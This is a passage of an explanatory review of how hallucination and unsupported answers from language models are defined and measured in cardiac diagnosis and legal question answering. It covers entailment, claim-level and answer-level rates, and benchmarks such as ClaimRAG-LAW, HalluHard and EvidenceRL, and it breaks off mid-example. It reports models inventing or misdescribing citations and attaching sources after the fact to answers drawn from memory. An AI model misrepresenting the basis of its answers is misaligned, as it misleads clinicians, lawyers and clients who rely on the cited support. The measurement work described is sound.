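# Hallucination and unsupported answers from language models in clinical diagnosis and legal reasoning: how they are measured and why they matter

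## What it means for an answer to be supported by evidence

An answer is supported by evidence when a text the reader can consult, such as a patient's record, a clinical guideline, a statute or a court decision, implies that the answer is true. Doctors and lawyers have long held that a diagnosis should follow from the findings and a statement of law from an authority. Both professions now use language models, which produce fluent text whether or not the evidence supports it. A model can name the right disease when nothing in the record points to it, or state the right legal rule but cite a real case about something else. Researchers detect and count such answers in several ways, and their counts depend heavily on what they choose to check.

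### Language models and retrieval

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of model errors about American case law, describes a language model as a function from text to text. Given a prompt, the model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a probability distribution over what could come next. The distribution comes from training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters (billions of numerical settings) until the model predicts a vast body of text well. The parameters then hold, in compressed form, much of what that text contains about hearts, drugs and lawsuits.

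When someone asks a question without attaching documents, the model can draw only on its parameters and the wording of the question. Researchers call this "closed-book" answering, and they call the material stored in the parameters "parametric knowledge". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the American school segregation case. The training text covers such a famous case many times. It may contain almost nothing about an obscure case, and the model can then produce a realistic-looking year that is right or wrong by chance.

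Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a model answer from retrieved documents, as in an open-book exam. A search component uses the question to search a document collection, either by keyword or by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and returns a few passages. The system adds those passages to the prompt alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text, often with citations. In the *Brown* example, the search would find the case in a legal database, and the model would only have to copy the year.

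In a RAG system, the retrieved passages are added to the prompt and the model's parameters stay the same. The model can draw on both, and nothing in the basic design gives the passages priority. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of cardiac diagnosis and bar exam questions, describes retrieved text in existing systems as a soft prompt where a constraint is needed. A patient's record that a doctor pastes into the prompt has no guaranteed priority either.

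### What "hallucination" covers

Any answer can be judged on whether it is true, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the model used that evidence to produce it. These properties are usually called correctness, support (or groundedness), and use of the source. The popular word for a failure, "hallucination", does not distinguish between them.

The term "hallucination" is unclear partly because its meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the document did not support, even if it happened to be true. They later separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the source, from "extrinsic" ones, which cannot be verified from the source.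 Once people began asking models questions without giving them a document, the word increasingly came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world.

Liu and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the difference between an answer that agrees with its source and one that is true. A passage in the prompt places Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every evaluation, which "reference world" they compare claims with, how much of that world the model had access to, and which source prevails when two conflict.

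Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident incorrectness, so a model that responds "I don't know" has not hallucinated. Magesh and colleagues count both false statements and false assertions that a source supports a statement. Tamo and colleagues first describe hallucinations as plausible answers that the evidence does not support, but their scoring table applies the label only to wrong answers that the evidence contradicts. A true claim that the evidence never mentions is a hallucination in the summarization tradition but not under Kim and colleagues' definition. Under Magesh and colleagues' definition, it depends on whether the answer cites a source for the claim. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its definition.

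### Claims and entailment

Support is easier to define if one first decides what needs supporting. A typical answer contains several statements, and the evidence may support only some of them. Evaluators therefore split an answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own. For example, "She has heart failure and her kidneys are working normally" contains two claims.

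Splitting an answer into claims takes some care. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a citation is attached to the single word "tallest". A checker has to use the rest of the sentence to reconstruct the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. The claims also need to keep any hedges because, as Liu and colleagues point out, "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims. In a clinic, for example, a suspected pneumonia is different from a confirmed one.

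The relation between evidence and a claim is called entailment, or natural language inference (NLI). A text entails a statement if someone reading the text would typically conclude that the statement is most likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof, and it runs in one direction, so a text can entail a statement that does not entail the text. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) presents a collection of text-statement pairs built from hospital notes. The instructions to the clinicians who wrote the pairs include an example in which the note records that a patient has type II diabetes.

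- That the patient has a chronic condition is implied.
- That the patient has high blood pressure is neutral: it might be so, but the note does not settle it.
- That the patient's insulin levels are normal without medication is contradicted.

In the middle case, high blood pressure is a good guess because it is common among people with diabetes, and for many patients the guess would be correct. But the sentence in the note does not establish that the patient has it.

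How much background knowledge a reader may use is a matter of convention. Romanov and Shivade let their clinicians use medical knowledge and common sense, so a note of raised ALT and AST, two liver enzymes, entails that the patient's liver tests are abnormal. The clinicians disagreed mostly about whether a statement was implied or neutral. One would go by what is generally true, while another would think of an exception, such as that the patient might be lying. Under the grading instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, common knowledge counts as supported even when no passage contains it, though a stricter grader would mark it unsupported.

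Lawyers need the same three-way division. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) tests whether a system can tell if a non-disclosure agreement entails, contradicts or does not mention each statement in a fixed list, such as that some obligations survive the end of the agreement. If the system answers that the contract entails or contradicts a statement, it must also identify the passages that justify the answer, in whole sentences or list items so that a lawyer can check them in context.

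From here on, a claim is supported, contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, as may an ungrounded claim as Jenkins and Cardei (2026) define it in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where the term means that the retrieved text does not support the claim. They also show that support depends on the text a claim is checked against. Their example is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph supports the claim by giving the figure as 40,625, and another contradicts it by giving 40,627, although the actual number of cases that day is the same.

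### Two worked cases

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has heart failure, and her doctor asks a model which type. The answer depends on her ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The type is called heart failure with preserved ejection fraction if the figure is normal, around 60%, and heart failure with reduced ejection fraction if it is 40% or below. Her ultrasound scan showed 60%, so the true answer is "preserved".

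Suppose a tenant asks a model how long a landlord has to return a deposit. In this invented state, the law allows 30 days, but until last year it allowed 45. The contents of the prompt and the model's answer can combine in six ways.

| Outcome | Heart failure | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | Record contains her scan (60%); answer "preserved" | Passage is the current statute; answer "30 days" |
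| Right but unsupported | Record contains no scan; answer "preserved" | Passage covers only the maximum deposit; answer "30 days" |
| Right but contradicted | Record contains another patient's scan (30%), filed by mistake; answer "preserved" | Passage is the repealed statute; answer "30 days" |
| Wrong but supported | Same misfiled scan; answer "reduced" | Same repealed statute; answer "45 days" |
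| Wrong and unsupported | No scan; answer "reduced" | Passage covers only the maximum deposit; answer "45 days" |
| Wrong and contradicted | Her scan (60%); answer "reduced" | Current statute; answer "45 days" |

A wrong answer that the evidence contradicts is the easiest to catch, since anyone who opens the record will find the 60% figure. This error can occur when what the model learned in training overrides the prompt. For example, years of older legal text containing the 45-day rule in the training data could outweigh one retrieved paragraph.

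The right but unsupported answer would earn full marks in any test that compares answers with a key. Preserved ejection fraction is common among older women with heart failure, so a model that only reproduces that pattern will often be right about them. It would give the same answer for another 74-year-old woman who has not had a scan, even though her ejection fraction may be 30%.

When an answer is supported but wrong, the fault is in the filing or the document collection, and checking only for support would not catch it. Computer scientists and lawyers use "grounded" differently. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows from the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues also require the source to be governing law, so an answer based on the repealed statute would not count as grounded.

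Tamo and colleagues call a correct answer that the evidence contradicts a "lucky guess". This may be a little harsh, since an attentive doctor might well distrust a scan that does not fit the patient, and a model trained on text about the new deposit law has some basis for answering "30 days". But the doctor would mention the discrepancy. If an answer does not mention it, the reader cannot tell whether the answer came from good judgement or luck.

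Omission can also make a supported answer incorrect. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of how AI agents use stored conversations, observes that an answer may rest entirely on its source and still leave out something the question asked for. For example, "30 days" would be supported but incomplete if the tenant had also asked about interest on the deposit.

Dahl and colleagues list three things to which an answer can be unfaithful: the prompt, the training data, and the world. An answer is unfaithful to the prompt if, for example, it mischaracterizes an opinion the model was meant to summarize. It is unfaithful to the training data if it has no basis in what the model learned, as when a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* correctly gives Voldemort's real name. In law this kind of departure can be welcome, since a new argument is by definition not in the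 training data. A legal answer is unfaithful to the world if it misstates the law. In a RAG system the retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so support is a form of fidelity to the prompt. If the prompt contains an error, a model cannot be faithful to both the prompt and the world. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the better choice may depend on the user, since people without a lawyer most need protection from false law, while an experienced lawyer may be less vulnerable to it.

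### Whether the model used the source

Suppose the deposit answer is right, the passage is the current statute, and the citation points to it. The model may still have produced "30 days" from its parameters and attached the statute afterwards because it looked suitable. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that exact sentence. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it, so a reader cannot tell which happened by comparing the two texts.

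They call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it, so support alone is not enough. A model can also draw on a passage and garble it, in which case the passage influenced the statement but does not support it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction for sources in general. A corroborative source backs the output, and the usual test is whether a reader could sensibly put "according to this source" in front of the sentence. A contributive source is a training text that influenced the output, though it may have little to do with the subject of the answer.

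Researchers have used "faithfulness" to describe both whether evidence supports an answer and whether the model used that evidence to produce it. In the *WinSyn* grading instructions, it means that an answer is grounded in the retrieved evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how models explain themselves, it means how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. Here, "supported" and "grounded" describe whether evidence backs a claim, and "citation faithfulness" means that the model relied on the source it cites. Tamo and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" ratio, which concerns support.

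### Why the reason matters as well as the answer

Doctors act on a diagnosis and keep revising it. Several standard heart failure drugs have much stronger evidence when the ejection fraction is reduced, so the type of heart failure affects the prescription. If the diagnosis rests on a scan, a colleague on the next shift can look at it, and if a new scan gives a different ejection fraction, doctors know at once what to revise. They can't check or update even a correct diagnosis this way if its basis isn't stated.

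For a judge, the reason is closer to being the answer itself. Courts in common law countries follow precedent, and a rule binds the parties because a statute or an earlier decision establishes it. An answer of "30 days" with no authority behind it is only an assertion. Opposing counsel cannot test it, and a court has no grounds to adopt it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented. Magesh and colleagues consider a real citation that fails to support its claim potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because it is harder to spot. Someone has to open the source, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

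## Checking an answer claim by claim and turning the checks into a rate

Checking by hand whether sources support a model's claims is slow. For *HalluHard*, a test of how often models make things up over several rounds of conversation, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduate students to check ten model answers about research papers against the papers themselves. The answers contained about 120 claims, and the work took around ten hours. Comparing several models takes thousands of such checks, so researchers hand most of them to a language model or a smaller classifier. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims, find evidence for each, give each a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

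### Claims, evidence and verdicts

Much of this procedure goes back to FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had models write biographies and used a GPT model to break the text into short statements. They then marked each statement as either supported by Wikipedia or not, and reported the proportion that was supported.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) changed both the unit being checked and the possible verdicts. It rewrites an answer as triplets, each consisting of two things and the relation between them. Suppose a model tells the tenant from the deposit example that the landlord has 30 days to return the money and owes 5% interest after that. The answer becomes (landlord, must return deposit within, 30 days) and (landlord, owes on late deposits, 5% interest). A checker then labels each triplet as entailed, contradicted or neutral, where neutral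 means that the evidence leaves the claim open. The interest claim would be neutral if the statute never mentions interest. FActScore had no separate label for such claims.

To test whether the unit of checking matters, Hu and colleagues had people label about 11,000 triplets from 2,100 answers by seven models. They then ran seven automatic checkers on the same answers, split into units of different sizes. The checkers did worst when they judged a whole answer at once. Their average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three labels equal weight, was about 5 points higher when they checked sentences and about 10 points higher when they checked triplets. Checking short phrases, as FActScore does, scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because the phrases can overlap. In the human labels, models contradicted the reference text less often when their prompts included evidence.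 On average, 25% of triplets contradicted it when models answered from memory, 13% when they had passages from a web search, and 6% when they had a clean document.

A checker may be given fixed evidence, such as the passages that a RAG system retrieved, or it may have to search for evidence. A poor search can make it reject a correct claim. SAFE, a widely used checker from 2024, searches Google for each claim and checks the claim against the snippets returned. In an example from Fan and colleagues, SAFE rejected a claim about rare particle decays because the snippets showed only a general review of the field, although the full text of that review discusses those decays. Long documents cause a related problem because some classifiers can process only a couple of hundred tokens at a time. Hu and colleagues split the reference text into pieces for these classifiers, so a claim that depends on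 two distant paragraphs may not be fully supported by any single piece.

### How scoring rules move the result

Graders also need a rule for claims that the evidence only partly supports. The faithfulness prompt in *WinSyn* offers three verdicts: supported, partially supported and unsupported. The score is the number of supported claims plus half the number of partially supported ones, divided by the total. Common knowledge counts as supported. The prompt has no verdict for contradiction, so a claim that the passages refute lowers the score no more than one they never mention. A separate "soundness" prompt has the judge compare the answer with a reference answer and deduct marks only for incorrect assertions, not for those it cannot verify. Fan and colleagues are stricter and treat a partly supported claim as a failure.

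Suppose an answer about heart failure makes ten claims. The passages fully support six, partly support two, and do not address the other two, one of which is common knowledge (that the heart pumps blood).

| Scoring rule | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Only full support in the passages counts | 40% |
| Common knowledge counts as well | 30% |
| Common knowledge counts, and partial support earns half credit (*WinSyn*) | 20% |
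| Only contradicted claims fail | 0% |

The choice of reference text matters as much. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compare each claim with the retrieved passages and with a reference answer, which they assume to be complete and correct. They call a claim a hallucination only if neither text entails it. If only the reference answer entails a claim, they call it "self-knowledge", on the assumption that the model drew it from its parameters. These correct but unsupported claims count toward a separate score instead of the hallucination rate. Developers would want that score to be low in a system that is supposed to answer from its documents.

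### Claim-level and answer-level rates

Once every claim has a verdict, there are two common ways to summarize the failures. Suppose a test has N answers, and answer i contains nᵢ claims, of which hᵢ fail.

- Claim-level rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N)
- Answer-level rate = (number of answers in which hᵢ is at least 1) ÷ N

Some researchers calculate hᵢ ÷ nᵢ for each answer and then average over the answers. They usually call the result a claim-level rate too, but it gives an answer with two claims the same weight as an answer with twenty.

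The answer-level rate depends heavily on length. If every claim failed independently with probability p, an answer with n claims would contain at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2%, that probability is 18% for ten claims and 33% for twenty.

### Eight legal systems

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report both rates for eight legal RAG systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They use ClaimRAG-LAW, a set of 317 questions with reference answers, which they describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). The set has 149 questions in English about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and answers, and one legal expert reviewed them.

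Each system combines a model with a search method, either BM25, which searches by keyword, or E5, which searches by meaning. Each method returns ten 600-token passages. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the benchmark paper) and GPT-5, the newest, which came out in August 2025.

Das and colleagues describe a hallucinated claim as one that is neutral or contradicted. Their results in the table are percentages, except for the number of claims. The "contradicted" columns give the share of answers with at least one contradicted claim.

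| System | Claims per answer, GDPR | Claim-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, GDPR | Contradicted, GDPR | Answer-level rate, civil code | Contradicted, civil code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 10.6 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 20.8 | 45.8 | 24.4 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 10.1 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 41.1 | 27.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
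| E5 + Llama | 9.2 | 9.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| E5 + Mixtral | 6.0 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 20.2 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 5.3 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

BM25 with GPT-5 has the lowest claim-level failure rate on the GDPR, at 1.5%, but 20.1% of its answers (30 of 149) contain a failing claim, mostly because the answers are long. They average 17.9 claims each, so if claims failed independently, about 24% of answers (1 − 0.985^17.9) would contain a failure. The observed share is lower, so failures cluster slightly in the same answers.

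The clustering looks stronger in the raw counts. Fifteen answers had one failing claim, eleven had two, three had three, and one had five, for a total of 51 failing claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. The published 1.5% is lower because it averages the per-answer rates, and claims in longer answers failed more often. If failures were independent, a rate of 1.9% per claim would affect about 29% of answers. One or two percentage points of the gap between that and the observed 20.1% arise because some answers are much longer than others.

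Three systems tie, each with at least one failing claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers, though their claim-level rates range from 1.5% to 3.4%. GPT-4 with E5 made 6.9 claims per answer, so it had far fewer chances to fail than GPT-5 with BM25. The three are equally good for a lawyer who wants to know whether an answer needs correcting, but GPT-5 gives more material with fewer errors to one who has to look up every statement anyway. In all eight systems, a failing answer most often contained one failing claim, but some contained many more, including an answer from GPT-5 with E5 on the civil code that contained nine.

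These rates understate how much of the text lacks support. For every system and both laws, the claim-level rate equals the benchmark paper's "hallucination" score. That score uses Ru and colleagues' formula, which counts a claim as a failure only if neither the passages nor the reference answer entails it. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the passages failed to entail about 14% of claims, but the reference answers entailed more than half of those, so the table shows 5.6%. If the claims were checked against the reference answers alone, 40.5% would fail, mostly because GPT-5 included information from the passages that the reference answers leave out.

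### Counting only contradictions

A claim that contradicts the law is usually worse than one missing from the passages, so Das and colleagues also report strict rates that count only contradicted claims. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the answer-level rate falls from 36.2% to 5.3% under the strict rule. This suggests that the system mostly added unsupported material and seldom misstated the regulation.

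But some of the strict rates are impossible under the published definitions. A claim is hallucinated if it is neutral or contradicted, and the strict rate counts only contradicted claims, so it cannot exceed the ordinary rate. It does in five of the table's sixteen pairs of answer-level rates, four of them on the civil code. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the ordinary rate is 8.3% (14 of 168 answers) and the strict rate is 16.6% (about 28). At least 14 answers must therefore contain a claim that was counted as contradicted but not as hallucinated.

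The likely cause is that the two rates come from different tests. Under Ru and colleagues' formula, a claim is supported if the reference answer or any one of the ten passages entails it. The strict rate follows Hu and colleagues, who look for a contradiction label. One article of a civil code may state a rule and another an exception to it, so a claim can agree with one passage and conflict with another. Such a claim would count towards the strict rate only.

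Labelling errors would have the same effect, and there are many. Das and colleagues' legal expert agreed with only 2.6% of RefChecker's contradiction labels on the GDPR and 24.2% of those on the civil code. The fall from 36.2% to 5.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often the system contradicts the law.

### False premises and different users

Some of the questions contain a false premise. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A good answer includes this correction. A model that accepts the premise has to make up the details.

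ClaimRAG-LAW contains only thirteen of these questions, and the results on them are erratic. Compared with general research questions, six of the eight systems had a lower answer-level rate on the eight GDPR questions, and six of the eight had a higher rate on the five civil code questions. BM25 with Mixtral failed all five civil code questions, while BM25 with GPT-5 passed all thirteen.

Better evidence comes from 142 further questions, half on each law, which an outside legal expert wrote by hand. Das and colleagues tested six of the systems on them, leaving out the two with Mixtral. The failure rate was higher on false-premise questions than on general research questions in ten of the twelve comparisons, one for each system on each law. BM25 with Llama failed on 53.9% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR, compared with 34.4% of the general ones. GPT-5 no longer had a perfect record,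 and with BM25 it failed on 30.8% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about the civil code.

Das and colleagues conclude that their main trends carry over to the expert's questions. That holds for BM25 with Llama, which had the highest answer-level rate on both laws. It holds less well for BM25 with GPT-5, which was the best system on the civil code in the benchmark but failed on 33.8% of the expert's civil code questions. E5 with Llama failed on the same share, and E5 with GPT-4 failed on 8.5%. On the GDPR, the answer-level rate of BM25 with GPT-5 rose only slightly, from 20.1% to 22.5%, while its answers shrank from 17.9 claims to 5.2 and its claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2%.

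The benchmark also labels each question as one that a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen might ask. Citizens' questions tend to ask for a single fact, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing, while experts' questions ask how provisions apply to a complicated situation. Das and colleagues conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging for these systems, but only some of their figures support this. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama failed on 26.2% of experts' questions and 80.0% of citizens' questions, but across all systems and both laws, citizens' questions had the lower answer-level rate in twelve of sixteen comparisons.

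The large gap on the civil code may have more to do with the search than with the users. The benchmark paper reports the share of claims in the reference answers that also appear in the retrieved passages. With BM25 on the civil code, this share is about 65% when Llama or Mixtral writes the answer and about 90% when GPT-4 or GPT-5 does. The search runs before the model writes the answer, so the share should be nearly the same for all four models. Llama and Mixtral apparently had worse passages to work from, which would help explain why they failed on more than 40% of civil code questions with BM25. With E5, where the four shares are within about one percentage point of each other, Llama had a lower rate on citizens' questions than on experts'.

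### Checking the source, then the statement

In the legal systems above, the checker already has the passages. When a model answers from memory and supplies its own citations, the checker first has to find out whether each cited source exists. Fan and colleagues define a hallucination as output supported by neither the documents in the prompt nor the knowledge in the model's parameters. Outsiders cannot see what a model learned in training, so in practice they tell the model to cite a source for every factual claim and then check the citations.

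In the first of two stages, the judge, GPT-5-mini with access to a search engine, looks for the cited source. Every detail in the citation has to match a real record. For a court decision, that includes the names of the parties, the volume and page of the law report, the court and the year. A citation with the wrong year fails even if the intended case is obvious. The judge once rejected a citation to a real physics article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645.

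If the source exists, the judge opens it, in full where possible, and compares it with the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support every part of it, so citing a real statute for a rule it does not contain counts the same as citing an invented statute. The judge does not count statements that the model flags as uncertain, or sources it cannot open for technical reasons. The software that extracts the claims skips those without a citation, so the judge does not check them.

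*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming. Of the 250 legal questions, 200 come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools, and a model wrote the other 50 in the style of California's bar exam. GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 medical questions from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those from NICE, which issues them in England. After each of the first two answers, another model asks a natural follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation contains three answers. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations each for law and medicine and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

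The table gives the percentage of checked claims that failed at either stage. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Released | Legal cases | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 52.8 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | December 2025 | 33.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | December 2025 | 35.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 44.8 | 85.6 |
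| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | November 2025 | 33.0 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | December 2025 | 55.7 | 88.1 |
| Kimi K2 thinking | November 2025 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

These models are now about a year old. Within each family, the newer or larger model usually did better. GPT-5-nano, the smallest in the test, failed on 77.3% of legal claims and 95.3% of medical ones. Even in the best legal results, about a third of cited claims lacked proper support. At that rate, if failures were independent, about 87% of answers with five cited claims would contain at least one failure.

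Web search helped a lot in medicine, where it cut the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 85.6% to 29.2%. In law it helped Opus less and didn't help GPT-5.2, whose rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, a difference too small to mean much with 1,500 claims. One possible reason is that bar exam questions depend on well-known doctrine, which a model may be able to cite from memory. A question about one particular guideline is much harder to answer that way.

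Web search is better at preventing invented sources than misread ones. Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately only for questions about research papers. On those questions, search reduced the share of claims with a missing or misdescribed source from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. The share whose content failed the check fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 thinking and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. In most of the remaining failures, therefore, the source is real but does not fully support what the model says about it. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because the models could not open PDF files from their search results.

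On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed on fewer claims with reasoning switched on, but more reasoning did not always help. It failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. In both law and medicine, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because the whole conversation is fed back into the model for each answer and the same wrong citations often reappear. In the research conversations, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, depending on the model.

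A claim-level rate of a third is about twice the highest rate that Das and colleagues found on the GDPR, which was 15.8% for Llama with BM25 on the expert's questions, even though Llama is a much weaker model than GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5. The main difference is the standard a claim has to meet. In Das and colleagues' test, the system answers from passages of a single law, and a claim passes if any of ten passages or the reference answer entails it. In *HalluHard*, the model has to choose a source from all of the law, cite it correctly, and describe it without adding anything the source doesn't support.

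## Scoring support and correctness together in cardiac diagnosis and bar exam questions

To measure how often a model reaches the right answer without support for it, an evaluator has to score each answer twice, once against an answer key and once against the evidence. Counting unsupported claims is not enough. Tamo and colleagues scored cardiac diagnoses and answers to American bar exam questions both ways. They also trained models to improve on both scores at once with EvidenceRL, a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers.

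The researchers tested eight open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-oss families, and used EvidenceRL to train five of them, which had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. These small models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages below are a poor guide to what a current system would score.

### The patients and their answer key

The patients come from *MIMIC-IV-Ext Cardiac Disease* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), a dataset drawn from a large database of anonymized hospital records. The dataset contains 4,761 records, each with one of 20 heart diseases as the main diagnosis. Heart failure and acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack) account for 59% of the records. A record includes the patient's complaint and history, the physical examination, imaging reports and laboratory results. Tamo and colleagues trained on 3,700 patients and held out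 1,000 for testing.

Cao and Zhao removed the sections headed "impression" and "final diagnosis" so that a model could not simply copy the answer. Some of the answer may remain, because the histories come from discharge reports, which doctors write at the end of a stay, and some records describe treatments that make sense only for one disease. The task is therefore closer to reading a finished file than to diagnosing a patient who has just arrived.

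The answer key consists of diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Tamo and colleagues kept only codes that begin with "I", which cover diseases of the heart and circulation. Most patients have other conditions too. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), which uses the same dataset, gives an average of 14.21 reference diagnoses per patient.

ICD-10 codes are a convenient but imperfect answer key. In *CardioVascBench*, a test built from Chinese cardiac records, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the codes exist for epidemiology and billing and may miss clinical detail. The 74-year-old woman in the running example might have the code for heart failure, a broad category that does not distinguish preserved from reduced ejection fraction. The key can also be incomplete, so Kong and colleagues warn that a diagnosis missing from it is not necessarily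 wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the main diagnosis first for 47.1% of patients, compared with 24.7% for Lingshu-7B, a small medical model. But only 11.4% of the diagnoses Claude listed were on the answer key, compared with 32.0% for Lingshu. The average key had 1.09 diagnoses, so a model that lists five will score low on precision even when it finds the right one.

In Tamo and colleagues' test, a model lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the first three count towards the main results. A program converts each diagnosis's name into numbers that represent its meaning, and counts the diagnosis as correct if its similarity to any diagnosis on the answer key exceeds 0.80. The accuracy measure, F1@3, combines the share of the three diagnoses that are correct with the share of the key that they cover. If the key has four diagnoses and the model's three each match a different one, those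 shares are 100% and 75%, and F1@3 is 86%.

Tamo and colleagues compared the program's decisions with those of an LLM judge. In answers from the trained models, the judge agreed with 98.0% of the matches the program accepted, but the program accepted only 58.0% of those the judge accepted. Many diagnoses therefore count as wrong because of their wording. The program was about equally strict with untrained models, so its strictness does not explain the improvements from training.

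### The bar exam questions

The legal questions come from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), which released 1,195 multiple-choice questions from past bar exams. According to Tamo and colleagues, the exams date from 1972 to 1998. Each question describes an invented dispute, offers four answers, and comes with one "gold" passage that helps to justify the right answer. To find the passage, a law student who already knew the answer identified the legal rule needed to reach it, searched a legal database for cases that state the rule, and copied out a short statement of it.

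In one example, a newspaper reports old rumours that Pauline, a prominent activist, is not her father's biological child. The statements are true, and Pauline sues for invasion of privacy. The gold passage lists defences to such a claim, including legitimate public interest, and states that truth is not one of them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason about the question to aid the search, and the reasoning it generated concluded that Pauline would lose because the statements were true. If the official answer is that she loses, GPT-3.5 reached the right answer for a reason that the passage contradicts.

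A gold passage usually states a rule that the reader must then apply. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the gold passages, its accuracy on their full set of questions, which includes some from a commercial practice book, rose from 37.8% to 57.4%. Even with the relevant rule in its prompt, the model still answered more than 40% of the questions incorrectly.

### How the support score works

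Tamo and colleagues use an entailment model to score support, which they call grounding. The model they use for the cardiac cases was trained partly on Romanov and Shivade's clinical sentence pairs. A full record is too long for this kind of model, so a program builds several shorter texts, called premises. Each premise combines the core history with either one other section of the record, such as the imaging report, or one retrieved passage.

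The score for each premise is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the premise implies the model's answer, minus its estimate of the probability that the premise contradicts it:

- s = P(entail) − P(contradict)

The score runs from −1, when the premise certainly contradicts the answer, to +1, when it certainly supports the answer. A premise irrelevant to the answer scores close to 0.

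Tamo and colleagues combine the scores from different premises in two ways. The maximum-magnitude rule keeps the score furthest from zero, with its sign, and the average rule takes the mean. Suppose a model diagnoses heart failure, and the record yields three premises:

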